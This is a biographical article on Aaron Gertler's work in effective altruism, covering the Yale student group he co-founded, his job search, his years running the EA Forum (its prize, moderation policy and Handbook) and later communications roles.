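# Aaron Gertler's career in effective altruism: Yale, the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours

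## Starting Yale's effective altruism group, 2014 to 2015

Aaron Gertler is a writer and editor who has spent most of his working life in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. He co-founded Yale University's student EA group in August 2014 and graduated in 2015. He then spent about a year at a software company, and freelanced and worked part-time until 2018. From 2019 to December 2021 he worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he ran the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. In January 2022 he moved to communications at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He left in 2025 and now writes web content for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Most of these dates come from his own Forum profile, and two staff pages, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Aaron Gertler* and Coefficient Giving's *Aaron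 Gertler*, are consistent with it.

Effective altruism took shape at Oxford in the late 2000s. Its followers try to work out which problems matter most, and then which charities and careers do the most to address them. Global poverty, animal suffering and the risks of artificial intelligence are common answers to the first question. Several organisations formed around this idea. GiveWell studies charities and recommends the few with the strongest evidence of good done per dollar. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, runs the EA Forum, a newsletter and the EA Global conferences. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large grantmaker close to the movement. 80,000 Hours researches and advises on careers that help with pressing global problems, and is named after roughly the number of hours in a working life.

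### From LessWrong to GiveWell

Gertler's path to effective altruism began with a conversation about Harry Potter. He was joking about the books in a college dining hall when a stranger recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist. Gertler (2023) says in *Life in a Day* that he never saw the stranger again. The story led him to LessWrong, a discussion site about clear thinking.

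In his second year, Gertler read the LessWrong essay "Privileging the Question". In *Aaron's Epistemics Stories*, he credits it with persuading him that news outlets of every leaning push the same small set of contentious issues, regardless of how much those issues matter. For years he had kept a journal of problems he hoped to solve someday. When he found GiveWell, he was happy to stop using the journal as a guide, because other people had spent years on a question he had only dabbled in. An old annoyance may also have helped a little. In *Seventeen reasons I'm here*, Gertler (2026) recalls raising money in high school for a charity that promised to end cancer, then learning that it mostly paid for patient support.

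The last step was a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer at Yale's law school, where Gertler first heard of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. He later joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a share of their income. He is wary of explaining his path this way, because hundreds of people heard the same talk and did not join. He gives some of the credit to *Life in a Day*, a documentary made from footage that people around the world shot on a single day in 2010, and he later showed it to the Yale group.

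Before he had a group to run, Gertler wrote two posts on LessWrong about his ideas. *Buying Debt as Effective Altruism?* (November 2013) began with Occupy activists who had bought more than $14 million of personal debt for $400,000 in order to cancel it. Gertler often saw $2,300 quoted as the cost of saving a life, and at the activists' price that sum would clear about $80,000 of debt. He raised the idea of a charity that would free people with good prospects from debt if they signed a contract to give away part of their future salary.

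Commenters objected that the debt was cheap because lenders expected to recover only about 3% of it, so clearing $80,000 on paper would improve the debtors' finances by closer to $2,300, though it would also end calls from collectors. Gertler had already conceded that the debt of people with good prospects costs more to buy. American tax law also treats forgiven debt as income, so the beneficiaries might owe tax on it. Jeff Kaufman, who later spoke to the Yale group, argues in *Debt Relief Is Bad Means Testing* that owing money is a poor sign of needing help, since many people are too poor to have a mortgage.

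The other post, *Rational Evangelism* (February 2014), matters more for what came next. In it, Gertler asked what people who worry about the far future could learn from religions with long experience of trying to save others from Hell. He admitted that he often passed up the chance to mention even GiveWell. He also complained that LessWrong's members, when they discussed borrowing from religion, focused mostly on social bonding and neglected spreading important ideas. One commenter disagreed, saying that bonding was "the most important thing" and that enjoyable meetups would do more than pitches to strangers. Gertler's LessWrong profile shows low scores for both posts, 17 points for the first and 12 for the second, though the second drew 151 comments.

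### The first year

Six months later he had a group, which he started with Tammy Pham, who served as co-president. Eli Mennerick calls Gertler the founder in *How to Solve Everything* (The New Journal, 2019), and so does Gertler on his Forum profile, but Coefficient Giving calls him a co-founder. Co-founder seems right, since Gertler names Pham in the first sentence of his fullest account of the year. Nearly everything known about the year comes from that account, which he wrote long afterwards with a journal from the time to check against.

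He began with friends who were interested, "or just nice", and recruited more people at the activities fair. One or two of them read LessWrong; nobody else had heard of effective altruism. The group ended up with a few final-year students and more first-years, and 8 to 10 people came to an average meeting. For advice he called three or four leaders of groups at other colleges, who were also largely improvising. He had no reading list or curriculum beyond a document of links to favourite articles, and he doubts he had really heard of CEA. He wasn't sure whether the group was for doing good directly, collecting pledges to donate, or talking about blogs.

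The group's events had mixed success. Shelly Kagan, a well-known Yale ethicist, came to dinner and criticized utilitarianism. Rob Mather, who runs the Against Malaria Foundation, spoke by video. Julia Wise and Kaufman, a couple known in the movement for how much they donate, drew the year's largest crowd, about 40 people. A lunch with the animal charity Mercy for Animals drew three people besides Gertler. The group also ran giving games, in which a passer-by gets a dollar and chooses a charity to receive it, though one student kept the dollar and walked off. The Life You Can Save, a charity that grew out of Singer's book of that name, gave $300 for the games, the only money the group received from outside Yale. Gertler paid most of the other costs himself.

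Most of the projects failed outright. Members planned an introductory website for high school students but never finished it. They called the staff who handle social responsibility at large companies and asked them to work with effective charities. Gertler found that a Yale student could easily get these people on the phone, but that their job was essentially marketing, and a charity nobody had heard of was no use to them. The group then asked Dean Karlan, a development economist at Yale, for a project with real impact. Karlan wanted help selling 200,000 handmade bags from Ghana. The students had the bags all year and never tried to sell any.

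Two fundraisers did work, bringing in between $10,000 and $15,000 for development charities, much of it from the group's members. Gertler thinks donors would have given all but perhaps $5,000 of this anyway. He does not explain how he reached that figure, so it is best read as a guess.

While the group was raising money, Gertler was writing his senior thesis in cognitive science on how charities raise it. *Charitable Fundraising and Smart Giving* (2015) aimed to review every experiment ever run on a fundraising technique. In a summary he later posted on the Forum, Gertler estimated that the work took about 300 hours. The psychologist Hedy Kober was his adviser, and Karlan was the second reader.

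About half the studies he found measured what people said they would give, or how they passed tokens around in an economic game, rather than real donations. He excluded those, with a few exceptions for research on evidence-based giving. That left around five studies per technique, many of them flawed and too different from one another to pool, so his advice to charities was modest: tell donors exactly what their money will do, describe one person the charity has helped, make giving feel like joining a winning side, and above all run experiments. Some techniques raised donations by 50% or more in the studies, but he could not tell whether charities were missing a huge opportunity or the results did not carry over to the real world. When a reader asked about the thesis years later, he said many of the papers had been quite bad.

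He also noted that almost every experiment tested only a single request for money, even though keeping existing donors matters more to most charities than finding new ones. His own group had a similar problem.

### Friendship against projects

By the end of the year, Gertler had come to agree with his LessWrong critic. He thought the group's main achievement was that its members became friends, and he was now very confident that social bonding was a better strategy for a student group than trying to do good directly. His happiest journal entries about the group concern strange conversations at dinner and film nights in dorm rooms.

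There is a decent case for putting friendship ahead of projects. Students have little time or experience, and most of the good they do will come after they graduate, so keeping them interested for a few years may matter more than anything the group sells or raises in the meantime. But Gertler's year was a poor test of the idea, because most of the projects he was comparing friendship with were never seriously tried. The bags, for example, stayed in storage. The fundraisers did get some effort, and they raised some money. At the $2,300 a life he had quoted in 2013 (with plenty of caveats), $5,000 would save about two people. That estimate was probably too optimistic, but it still isn't obvious that a year of good dinners did more good than the fundraisers.

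Gertler found that the ideas drew people in with almost no help from him. He only had to explain the basics, and plenty of students would come to a meeting. Many came once or twice, saw how chaotic it was, and never returned. By his account, they left because of bad organisation, which being good company doesn't fix. The friendships formed among those who stayed, and the journal describes their evenings.

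Gertler also invited members of every nonprofit group on campus to a mixer, hoping to win over the more altruistic ones. He recruited none of them that day, but somebody's roommate, who had come for the free alcohol, went on to lead the effective altruism group for several years and then to work full-time in jobs that support the movement. Gertler, who only found this out years later, thinks the mixer was probably the most impactful thing he did all year. It achieved what the phone calls to companies did not, though a single case doesn't prove that bonding works.

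Organisers still disagree about how polished a group should be. Micah, who leads the group at Binghamton University, argues in *The case against acting professional when starting an EA* that a new club's one advantage over a big organisation is that its founder can talk like a human being. Gertler, who has run a less professional group, is amused by complaints that today's groups seem too professional, though he agrees that this isn't ideal.

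### The group after Gertler

The first-years took over in 2015, and Gertler left for his first employer, where he started another group. The New Journal reported that by early 2019 the Yale group had about 700 students and recent graduates on its mailing list, of whom 25 were actively involved. That was more than the 8 to 10 people who came to a meeting in 2014, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

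The group now had the structure that Gertler had lacked. It centred on a selective fellowship, a semester-long course of readings and discussions. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on qualities such as altruism and open-mindedness, and roughly the top 15 got places. In the summer of 2020, Yale ran an online round with students from McGill and Northeastern. The *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* records 80 applications for 16 places and average attendance of 95%. Of the 12 fellows from the three universities, 10 joined the boards of their own groups. The organisers partly credited selection for these results, but also noted that students had little else to do that summer.

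Two of Yale's organisers, McCurdy and Woodside, then checked whether the interview scores had predicted how involved fellows became afterwards. For each of four rounds of the fellowship, they ranked the fellows by later involvement, from those who dropped out and lost contact to those who became president of the group, and compared this with the interview ranking. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. None was statistically distinguishable from zero.

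Commenters fairly objected that the group had scores and outcomes only for people it admitted, and that a useful score may not predict outcomes among people who all scored well. One pointed out that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to pick tall ones. McCurdy and Woodside replied that the problem was milder in the two spring rounds, when they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed. The samples were also small. With at most 17 people in a ranking, only a correlation of about 0.5 or higher would have been distinguishable from chance. The scores may therefore have had some value that the analysis missed, but the interviews took the organisers many hours and they could not show any benefit. They stopped advising other groups to be selective and decided to admit everyone above a basic standard, up to 30 people at a time.

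The check came about because a couple of fellows who barely got in had become extremely engaged. Gertler's story about the roommate at the mixer is a smaller example of the same thing, and it suggests that groups benefit from staying open to newcomers. The story also makes it hard to judge how much he contributed to the later growth. He got the group going and, by luck, brought in a future leader, but other students built the fellowship. Groups were starting at other colleges too, so somebody else might well have founded one at Yale.

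Recruitment at Yale became harder after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud in November 2022, a board member says in The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out*. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors. The Yale group ended its advanced fellowship in the fall of 2023. It also moved from an office high above the New Haven Green to a basement classroom. Gertler remembers an early version of Princeton's group folding almost at once, but *Building a Campus EA Group in No Time* describes a revived group with 150 students in its summer programme.

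Yale's group is still running in 2026. *Yale Effective Altruism*, a page on the website of Dwight Hall, Yale's umbrella body for student service, lists an eight-week fellowship, a reading group, drives for donation pledges and monthly volunteering at a sanctuary for farmed animals. The group holds weekly dinner discussions, much as it did in 2014. Members also go on retreats, including one to a rented house near the beach in Stonington, Connecticut. Gertler never considered such a trip in his year because it would have cost too much.

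## From job rejections to the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2015 to 2018

After Yale, Gertler took the best-paid job he could find, a kind of technical support at the hospital software company Epic. He wanted savings so that he could be flexible later, and Epic was in a cheap city. He stayed for 16 months. The effective altruism group he started there was less fun to run than the one at Yale, because people with full-time jobs didn't want extra meetings and his co-organisers kept leaving for other jobs. By the spring of 2018 only one of his two groups still existed, which must have been Yale's.

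Most of what follows comes from Gertler's own essay *Recovering from Rejection* (2023) and from shorter accounts he posted earlier on the EA Forum.

In late 2016 he applied to GiveWell, which rejected him at the last stage. His grades had been middling and he had done little research in college, so he concluded that he wasn't qualified for any job in effective altruism. He didn't apply for another one for well over a year.

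Gertler moved to San Diego and worked as a tutor and freelance writer. Tutoring took up most of his hours and covered his rent within a year, though he later called it kind of useless. Through an old connection, he met a couple who ran a foundation close to effective altruism. For about a year, he worked for them five to ten hours a week, reading papers and emailing charities with questions. At first he agreed to every request, but after noticing that the person in charge forgot about half of them, he began to push back on any that didn't serve the foundation's main goals. He still wondered whether his work improved the foundation's giving.

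The foundation work also nearly led to a job. The head of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, wanted a research assistant for his university lab, but Gertler had forgotten the statistical programming he had learned in college.

### The 2018 search

In early 2018 Gertler applied for a research job at Open Philanthropy. He says in the essay that someone there emailed him an invitation to apply, and elsewhere that he saw the job in the organisation's newsletter, which may be the same email. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes the round from the employer's side. Applicants faced a résumé screen, three remote tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 of the strongest to a three-month trial in person, and 12 took part. It hired five people in all, one of them without a trial.

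Gertler says he reached the last step. He spent 18 to 22 hours on the process, including a test of about 12 hours, and earned $1,100. He never mentions the three-month trial, so he probably means the interview that decided who would be invited to it. He still got far in a round where more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés.

He took this second rejection much as he had the first, and went back to looking at coding bootcamps. He also filled in a short survey on the 80,000 Hours website for people interested in operations, the work of keeping an organisation running. Open Philanthropy's head of operations then invited him to apply for a job. He spent two and a half hours on a test, but Open Philanthropy hired someone else before he got much further. It did refer him to CEA, which was about to hold a workshop in the Bay Area for people who wanted operations jobs. The workshop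 was only weeks away, but as a freelancer he could go at short notice.

At the workshop he met staff from many organisations, talked to an 80,000 Hours adviser, and heard about many jobs he hadn't known existed. He then helped at another CEA event, and CEA passed his name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. That led to contract work on workshop operations, including some for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches clear thinking.

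He applied to about ten places, spent about 130 hours on applications, interviews and trials, and earned about $3,000 for the trial work. A single trial at CEA, lasting a week and a half, accounted for roughly 60 of those hours and $1,500 of the pay. The only employer he applied to outside effective altruism was the news site Vox, for its Future Perfect section. He did about seven hours of unpaid writing for Vox, which he says never replied.

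In his essay, he counts seven or eight applications and 18 months adrift, whereas he had earlier counted ten applications and 16 months. The totals probably differ because he counted over different periods. Two of the ten were the applications to Open Philanthropy that he began before the workshop, which leaves eight. Sixteen months would run roughly from Epic to the Open Philanthropy application, and 18 months to the workshop.

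He went to Oxford for the CEA trial. To save CEA money, he took the cheapest room he could find instead of the hotel it recommended. The room had bad plumbing, and his drunken hosts locked themselves out in the middle of the night. He was visibly nervous during the trial and told people so. CEA had about as many open posts as people on trial, so his chances were good by then. He already had an offer from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, though he thinks few people had applied. He chose CEA, where he would run the EA Forum and write, a job he had learned about only partway through the trial.

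### "Recovering from Rejection"

Gertler thinks he was wrong to take rejections from two of the movement's most selective employers as proof that he was unqualified, since getting so far with both suggested that he was a decent candidate. From 2016 to 2018 he spent many hours on general job sites but never searched for "effective altruism jobs". It also didn't occur to him that effective altruism organisations needed writers, although he had edited magazines in college and been paid to write. He assumed there was a limitless supply of mathematicians with better grades than his. In the hiring he later saw, mostly for operations and content jobs, the person hired was more often someone who "works hard and asks good questions".

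He would advise his younger self to look for openings and apply, since a weak application takes a hiring manager only a couple of minutes to review. That seems right, but it might not have worked as well in 2016 as he thinks. He found his eventual job through a trial at CEA, and he could not have found it with a web search two years earlier. His 2018 résumé also featured the foundation and his copywriting more prominently than tutoring, so some of the time he regrets was probably useful. He says he doesn't know how much the foundation job counted.

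The essay began as notes for a colleague at CEA who was preparing online courses and had asked what made him start caring about good epistemics, the habits that lead to accurate beliefs. He wrote a quick, rambling answer and expected her to ignore it or cut it to a few lines, but it went straight into the curriculum of the *In-Depth EA Program*. In this eight-week course, groups of four to eight people meet weekly to discuss readings.

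Over the next two years, perhaps a dozen people wrote to tell Gertler how much the piece had helped them. Judging by the emails, he says, it seems to be the most important thing he has written, though he adds that this isn't a high bar. He published a lightly edited version on the Forum in July 2023. One commenter said it had made them a little less underconfident. Another said a call with Gertler in early 2021 had been very encouraging but hadn't led directly to anything concrete.

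People unmoved by an essay rarely write to say so, and none of these readers is on record as getting a job because of it, but a dozen unprompted emails about one course reading is still a lot.

### How much was luck

Gertler says it was "all luck", since he deletes a lot of emails, skips a lot of surveys, and could easily have skipped the one from 80,000 Hours. A footnote calls this an exaggeration, because 80,000 Hours ran the survey and Open Philanthropy passed on his details so that people like him wouldn't be overlooked.

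The footnote is more accurate, but it leaves out the advantages he already had. In an earlier account he listed several that most people would struggle to copy: a Yale degree, outstanding test scores, and a long history in the movement, including involvement in one of its first university groups. Connections like these mattered in the round that rejected him. Muehlhauser reports that 90% of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's tests had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and that none were found by approaching strangers.

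But the same report supports Gertler's main point. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was poor at judging applicants and had no good idea of most candidates' fit until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people it turned down could excel there later, and it eventually hired Gertler.

### Applicants who kept going

Another applicant did what Gertler wishes he had done and still received no offers. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), written under a pseudonym, lists 20 applications in 12 months. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers. The search took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, more than twice Gertler's 130 hours, and included some of the same organisations. Open Philanthropy rejected the applicant from its research round after an early test, and CEA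 did so after an interview for an operations job. The applicant dropped out of three of the 20 processes, including two at other organisations where Gertler had applied.

The post plainly struck a nerve. The EA Forum's *Rejections* page shows 429 points for it, against 188 for Gertler's essay.

Success stories are also biased, because people usually tell them after something has worked out, when hindsight makes the wandering look like a path. *Not Knowing How This Ends* (August 2026) makes this point from the perspective of someone who left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 and has had a steady stream of rejections since. Gertler wrote his story after he had built a career in the movement.

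*Thank You For Your Time* (2024), a survey of 91 people looking for work in effective altruism, gives some support to his diagnosis. Respondents mentioned low confidence and similar personal difficulties as obstacles 15 times and competition 13 times, though the most common obstacle was the need to change fields, with 19 mentions. Among those who described how the search felt, 89% said something negative. The survey went out through channels that job seekers use, so it would have missed most people who had already found a job.

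### Applicants per post

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published figures for 12 vacancies it filled or tried to fill between January 2021 and April 2022. Its main roles drew 54 applications each on average and led to one offer each. CEA described an applicant's chances as similar to the industry average, but a commenter objected that its benchmark was about one offer per 12 applicants. CEA replied that the number of applicants depends heavily on how widely it advertises, and that its final stages were closer to the benchmark, with one in seven candidates getting through compared with one in five elsewhere.

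More recent counts are mostly higher. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, reports applying for about 25 jobs in roughly six months. Most drew 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy drew more than 1,200. A hiring manager at 80,000 Hours replied that the five rounds she had run drew between 91 and 137 each, though she thought another round there had drawn about 500. Mieux Donner, a small French organisation that raises money for effective charities, had 424 applications in 2026 for two planned posts and hired three people, one of them part-time. For comparison, CharityJob's *Recruiter Insights for April 2026* (2026) gives an average of 55 clicks on the "Apply" button per job on its British site, and not every click becomes an application.

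These totals make the odds look worse than they are for a serious candidate. One commenter told Ball that most of the 1,200 were surely low-effort applications with no chance. At Mieux Donner, more than half of the applicants failed the first screen, and about one application in six showed signs of unedited AI writing. But good candidates also struggled there. Of the 163 people who did the long practical task, 27 passed, and scores on the written application barely predicted who would pass.

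If every application had CEA's odds of one in 54, and each result were independent, a person who applied for 20 jobs would have about a 69% chance of getting no offers. The odds are better in late rounds, but not by enough to make Gertler's reading of his own case sensible. Mieux Donner told its finalists that they had a 20% to 30% chance of an offer. At 25%, someone who reaches two final rounds has a 56% chance of failing both.

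The weak point in this sum is the assumption that the outcomes of applications are independent. Farestvedt and Williamson, who wrote *Applying to EA orgs?* (2025), are recruiters at Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities. Farestvedt spent over 100 hours applying to 16 organisations before getting the job. But Williamson, her manager, describes a "good applicant doom loop", in which someone passes the early stages everywhere but keeps failing late for the same reason. The reason may be inexperience, an abrasive manner, or just a badly laid out CV. Different hiring managers often notice the same gap, so ten more applications will mostly lead to more test tasks rather than a job. Williamson suggests asking for a short feedback call and trying different kinds of jobs, including some outside the movement.

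*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* (2025) is more hopeful about the rejections. It argues that even 30 of them are weak evidence about whether a person can do good with their career, and recommends building skills elsewhere for a few years. One commenter with more than nine years of experience outside the movement replied that coming back can also be close to impossible.

Gertler's advice suits the person he was in 2016, who had applied once and stopped. A first application takes little time for either side, and Mieux Donner spent about five minutes reading each one. The advice is less useful to someone with 20 rejections late in the hiring process, for whom one more full process at Mieux Donner would take about six hours.

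Employers could help both kinds of applicant by being frank about the odds. *The Cost of Rejection* (2021), by a therapist who works with people in the movement, suggests that job adverts tell readers the post is very competitive, but that people are bad at judging themselves and should apply anyway. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) calls for employers to publish statistics from past hiring rounds, as a few organisations already do.

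## Running the EA Forum, 2018 to 2021

Gertler's title at CEA was Content Specialist. He ran the EA Forum (except for its engineering), wrote the EA Newsletter, and edited much of what CEA sent out. In 2021 he also described himself as the Forum's lead moderator.

Gertler probably started the job a little before 2019, the start date on his profile. He greeted users in *Welcome to the new forum!* (Gertler, 2018) on 7 November 2018, when the site relaunched on LessWrong's software. His last day was 10 December 2021, which fits his own summary that he ran the Forum for three years.

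In July 2021 he very roughly estimated how he spent his time. About 25% went on writing and editing for other people, such as CEA's progress reports and drafts that users sent him. Another 25% went on things he published himself, mainly the newsletter, a digest of Forum posts and announcements of prizes. Email and meetings with people outside CEA took 20%, planning and internal meetings 15%, and text for CEA's websites the last 15%. He said most of the job felt like handling a constant stream of people wanting things while trying to find time for larger projects.

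### Getting people to write

In July 2019 Gertler offered to comment on anyone's draft, and by the time he left he had done this for a few hundred people. He organised question-and-answer sessions in which a guest replies to readers in the comments, and wrote a guide to running them. The guests in May 2021 were the writers Tim Ferriss and Michael Pollan and the psychedelics researcher Matthew Johnson. His profile also lists monthly threads for newcomers, a writing workshop, and a plea to readers to tell authors when they like a post.

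Volunteers helped Gertler with the Forum's wiki, a set of reference pages about the movement's ideas. The Forum introduced topic tags in June 2020, and Gertler announced plans for the wiki in March 2021. A month later he launched an "editing festival", with prizes, to get users to work on it.

One of Gertler's simplest ideas seems to have worked best. His *You should write about your job* (2021) argued that anyone with a job is among the movement's leading experts on it, and can describe it without reading anything or having any opinions. His template needed only about three paragraphs, covering what the person did before, how the application went and what the work is like. He encouraged people to mention jobs they had been turned down for, so that readers would find the job market less intimidating. Within four weeks, seven other people had posted about their jobs, including an economics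 professor, a pharmaceutical chemist and a web developer. More followed over the next few years, all writing without pay.

### The Forum Prize

The Forum Prize paid its winners and cost roughly $20,000 a year. CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020* describes a typical round. The five judges were Gertler; Peter Hurford and Rob Wiblin, who were among the users with the most points when the new site launched; and two others with a record of strong posts, who went by Larks and Khorton. Each judge had ten votes a month and could give at most three to any one post. Unused votes carried over, so a judge who cast seven one month had thirteen the next.

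Judges could not vote for their own posts or those of colleagues. The rules also excluded CEA's administrative announcements, bare links to other people's work, and posts with no net gain in points from readers. Otherwise, judges used their own criteria. The stated aim was to reward posts that were well researched, well organised, and written to inform readers rather than just persuade them.

Buck Shlegeris won that month's first prize, $750, for "My personal cruxes for working on AI safety", the edited transcript of a talk. A crux is a point that would change someone's mind if they came to believe it was false. Gertler, who wrote the announcement in his own voice rather than the judges', thought that laying out cruxes helped readers see where they disagreed. He also quoted a reader who liked how often Shlegeris said he didn't know something. Michael St. Jules won $500 for a post on biases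 in how the movement compares problems, and Marisa Jurczyk won $250 for a study of why people drift away from it. Gertler also picked four comments to receive $50 each, though the other judges could veto his choices.

Shlegeris had come first for the second time in three months. He and Ben Kuhn had won more money than anyone else, by Hurford's count that summer.

In *How should we run the EA Forum Prize?*, Gertler (2020) reported that fewer users found the prize motivating than he had hoped, and asked for other ways to spend the money. One past winner wanted to end it, calling it "distracting and unnecessarily divisive". Another user, Richard Ngo, found it so motivating that he suspected it made him write more for the Forum than he should. Pablo Stafforini suggested testing the prize by offering it only to users whose names began with A to L and seeing whether their posts improved.

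CEA continued the prize and in 2021 ran a weaker test, comparing how often winners posted in the six months before and after each prize. The control group was authors who had never won but had written a post with more than 50 points. Winners did not start posting more often.

Larks objected that the incentive should work before someone wins, by getting them to put more effort into a post. Another user said the prize had made him polish his writing and therefore publish less, which he thought was good for the Forum. Under CEA's test, that would count as a failure. Gertler had better evidence from interviews with dozens of users and surveys of hundreds more, in which few said the prize made them write. But one reader admitted that, because hoping to win had felt arrogant, they had probably told CEA the prize made no difference, which they now thought was false.

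After three years, CEA couldn't show whether the prize worked, which seems a good enough reason to spend the money on something else.

Ending the prize most clearly hurt readers. After Gertler announced the last round in *EA Forum Prize* (2021), several people said they had relied on the prize to find good posts. One had read two of the five winners beforehand, and read one and a half more because of the announcement. Gertler replied that about 700 people opened the email digest each week, many more than looked at an average prize announcement. But the digest was much less selective than the prize, and these readers wanted a selective list.

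In September 2021 he launched a creative writing contest with $22,000 in prizes, slightly more than the Forum Prize cost in a year. CEA's first impression was that the contest drew much more engagement than the prize. The comparison favors the contest because it was new and offered all its money at once. In December, days before leaving, he helped start a review of effective altruism's first decade, which restored some of the lost selection of posts. According to the *EA Forum Review* page, users nominated posts from before 2021, reviewed them and then voted, with up to $15,000 in prizes.

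### Moderation

Three months before the 2020 American election, Gertler's *Politics on the EA Forum* set out a policy on political posts. It banned none of them, but it kept posts for or against a candidate off the homepage, along with posts on policies only thinly connected to the movement's main causes. Readers could still find these elsewhere on the site. The homepage could include posts on general methods for judging candidates and on policy directly tied to those causes, such as a campaign to increase Canadian aid. Gertler worried that party politics tends to take up more and more of a movement's attention. He allowed for exceptions, such as if a "Destroy Human Civilization" party led the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

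A reader later objected that no official list of main causes exists, so nobody can say which connections are too weak. The reader also thought the policy could hide very effective political work and proposed a trial period without it.

CEA was still using the policy four years later. In *Politics and the EA Forum* (2024), a user complained on election day that the vote would matter more to most of the movement's causes than anything else that year, and a Forum staff member replied by quoting Gertler's text. The *Guide to norms on the Forum* also refers to it. The complaint has some force, because keeping a post off the homepage does little harm when the subject is minor, but the policy applies equally to a candidate whose victory could decide the fate of a major cause.

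The best-documented moderation decision dates from 12 May 2021, when the moderators banned one user for a year for his behaviour on the Forum. They also publicly warned another user, Halstead, who had made accusations against him without giving evidence. Halstead had privately shown Gertler that the accusations were broadly correct, and the warning was only about how he had presented them.

Several users thought this was a mistake. One argued that readers clearly valued Halstead's comment, which had 143 points from 56 votes. A second had supported the accusations, also without evidence, and asked why the moderators hadn't warned him too. Someone else feared that it would become even harder to raise concerns about a person's character.

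Gertler, who had drafted the message, apologised to Halstead. He said "warning" was the wrong word, that he should have talked to Halstead privately first, and that it was unfair to single him out. He still defended the norm. A fairly new user had written to him, confused about why people were attacking the banned man, and Gertler wanted such users to be able to follow the argument. He also refused to take a comment's points into account, because he associated giving valued users more leeway with bad results in many other places.

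He was probably right about the points, since otherwise popular users could make accusations that unpopular ones could not. But the norm is hard on people who have good reasons to keep their evidence private, as Halstead said he did.

The dispute led to a broader complaint. In *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense* (2021), a user who had proposed much narrower rules in 2014 argued that moderators should stop policing tone, and guessed that the site would be better if they moderated half as much. Gertler replied that since the relaunch, the moderators had issued two temporary bans and sent 26 private messages about rule-breaking. Half of the messages were about off-topic or unintelligible posts, and seven were about rudeness. Two were sent to people suspected of mass downvoting, through a system that hid the recipients' identities from the moderators.

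Moderators issued public warnings about once a month, roughly half of them for rudeness. The Forum was getting about 40 comments a day, which works out to around one warning for every 1,200 comments. The user who had complained found this reassuring. The rate suggests that moderators rarely stepped in, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because one visible warning can make many other people more careful. Gertler said he heard that there was too little moderation of rudeness about as often as he heard that there was too much. He planned to write "we suggest" more often and "please don't do this" less.

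### The Handbook and longtermism

People had argued about the choice of causes in CEA's *Effective Altruism Handbook*, an introduction for newcomers, before Gertler worked on it. Commenting on *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook*, which introduced the second edition, one reader said the change from earlier introductions strengthened a sense that there were two types of effective altruism. One focused on global health and farm animals, where the evidence is more direct. The other prioritized the long-term future, a view called longtermism, whose most prominent cause is the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.

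In September 2019 Gertler asked Forum users what a third edition of the *EA Handbook* should include. CEA announced the first part in May 2020, in *EA Handbook, Third Edition*, and said the handbook aimed to describe the movement's core ideas accurately and fairly. The new edition was a series of Forum posts instead of a PDF, which made it easier to revise.

Readers objected again. One critic found that CEA's introductory fellowship, an eight-week course for students, devoted three of its five sections on causes to longtermism and included no readings that criticised it. The critic had raised this with Gertler, who said that people outside longtermism had had little or no input. But someone else at CEA recalled that staff had consulted some of these people, including earlier critics, and that Gertler had not led the project. The critics' figures cover longtermism as a whole and do not separate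 out AI.

After leaving CEA, Gertler said he wouldn't claim that the third edition was representative, or that he was satisfied with it when it came out. He left with 19 pages of notes on possible changes. He had asked people working on animals and global development for comments but got no reply. A critic suggested that they didn't reply because they didn't expect CEA to listen. That may be so, but people also often ignore requests for unpaid work.

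### AI risk on the Forum

The same argument arose in November 2019, when Gertler published *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*. The survey went to 56 people CEA had invited to a private event because it saw them as shaping the movement's direction, and 33 filled it in. On average they wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to the long-term future, including about 30% to AI, and 24% to nearer problems such as global health and farm animals. Most of the rest was for building the movement and research into priorities.

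Critics asked why DeepMind, an AI company, was on the list of respondents' employers when the Against Malaria Foundation was not. One worried that readers would take the 30% for AI as the view of the whole movement. Gertler, who had not chosen the guests, agreed that the event leaned towards longtermism. He put little weight on the figures for causes, since most respondents had probably answered very quickly. He thought they were mainly useful for spotting extremes, such as a cause to which most leaders would give nothing.

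*New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core* later compared these answers with a survey of about 2,500 people in the movement and found that the leaders' priorities matched those of the more engaged half fairly well. This supports the leaders' case less than it seems to, because people who dislike a movement's priorities have less reason to stay engaged.

Gertler also shared other people's work on AI through linkposts, which are Forum posts that link to work published elsewhere. In September 2020 he linked to a report on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, a figure that matters for guessing when machines might do so. That December he linked to Open Philanthropy's account of its grants on AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Judging by their titles, only about half a dozen of his roughly 200 posts between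 March 2019 and his departure were about AI.

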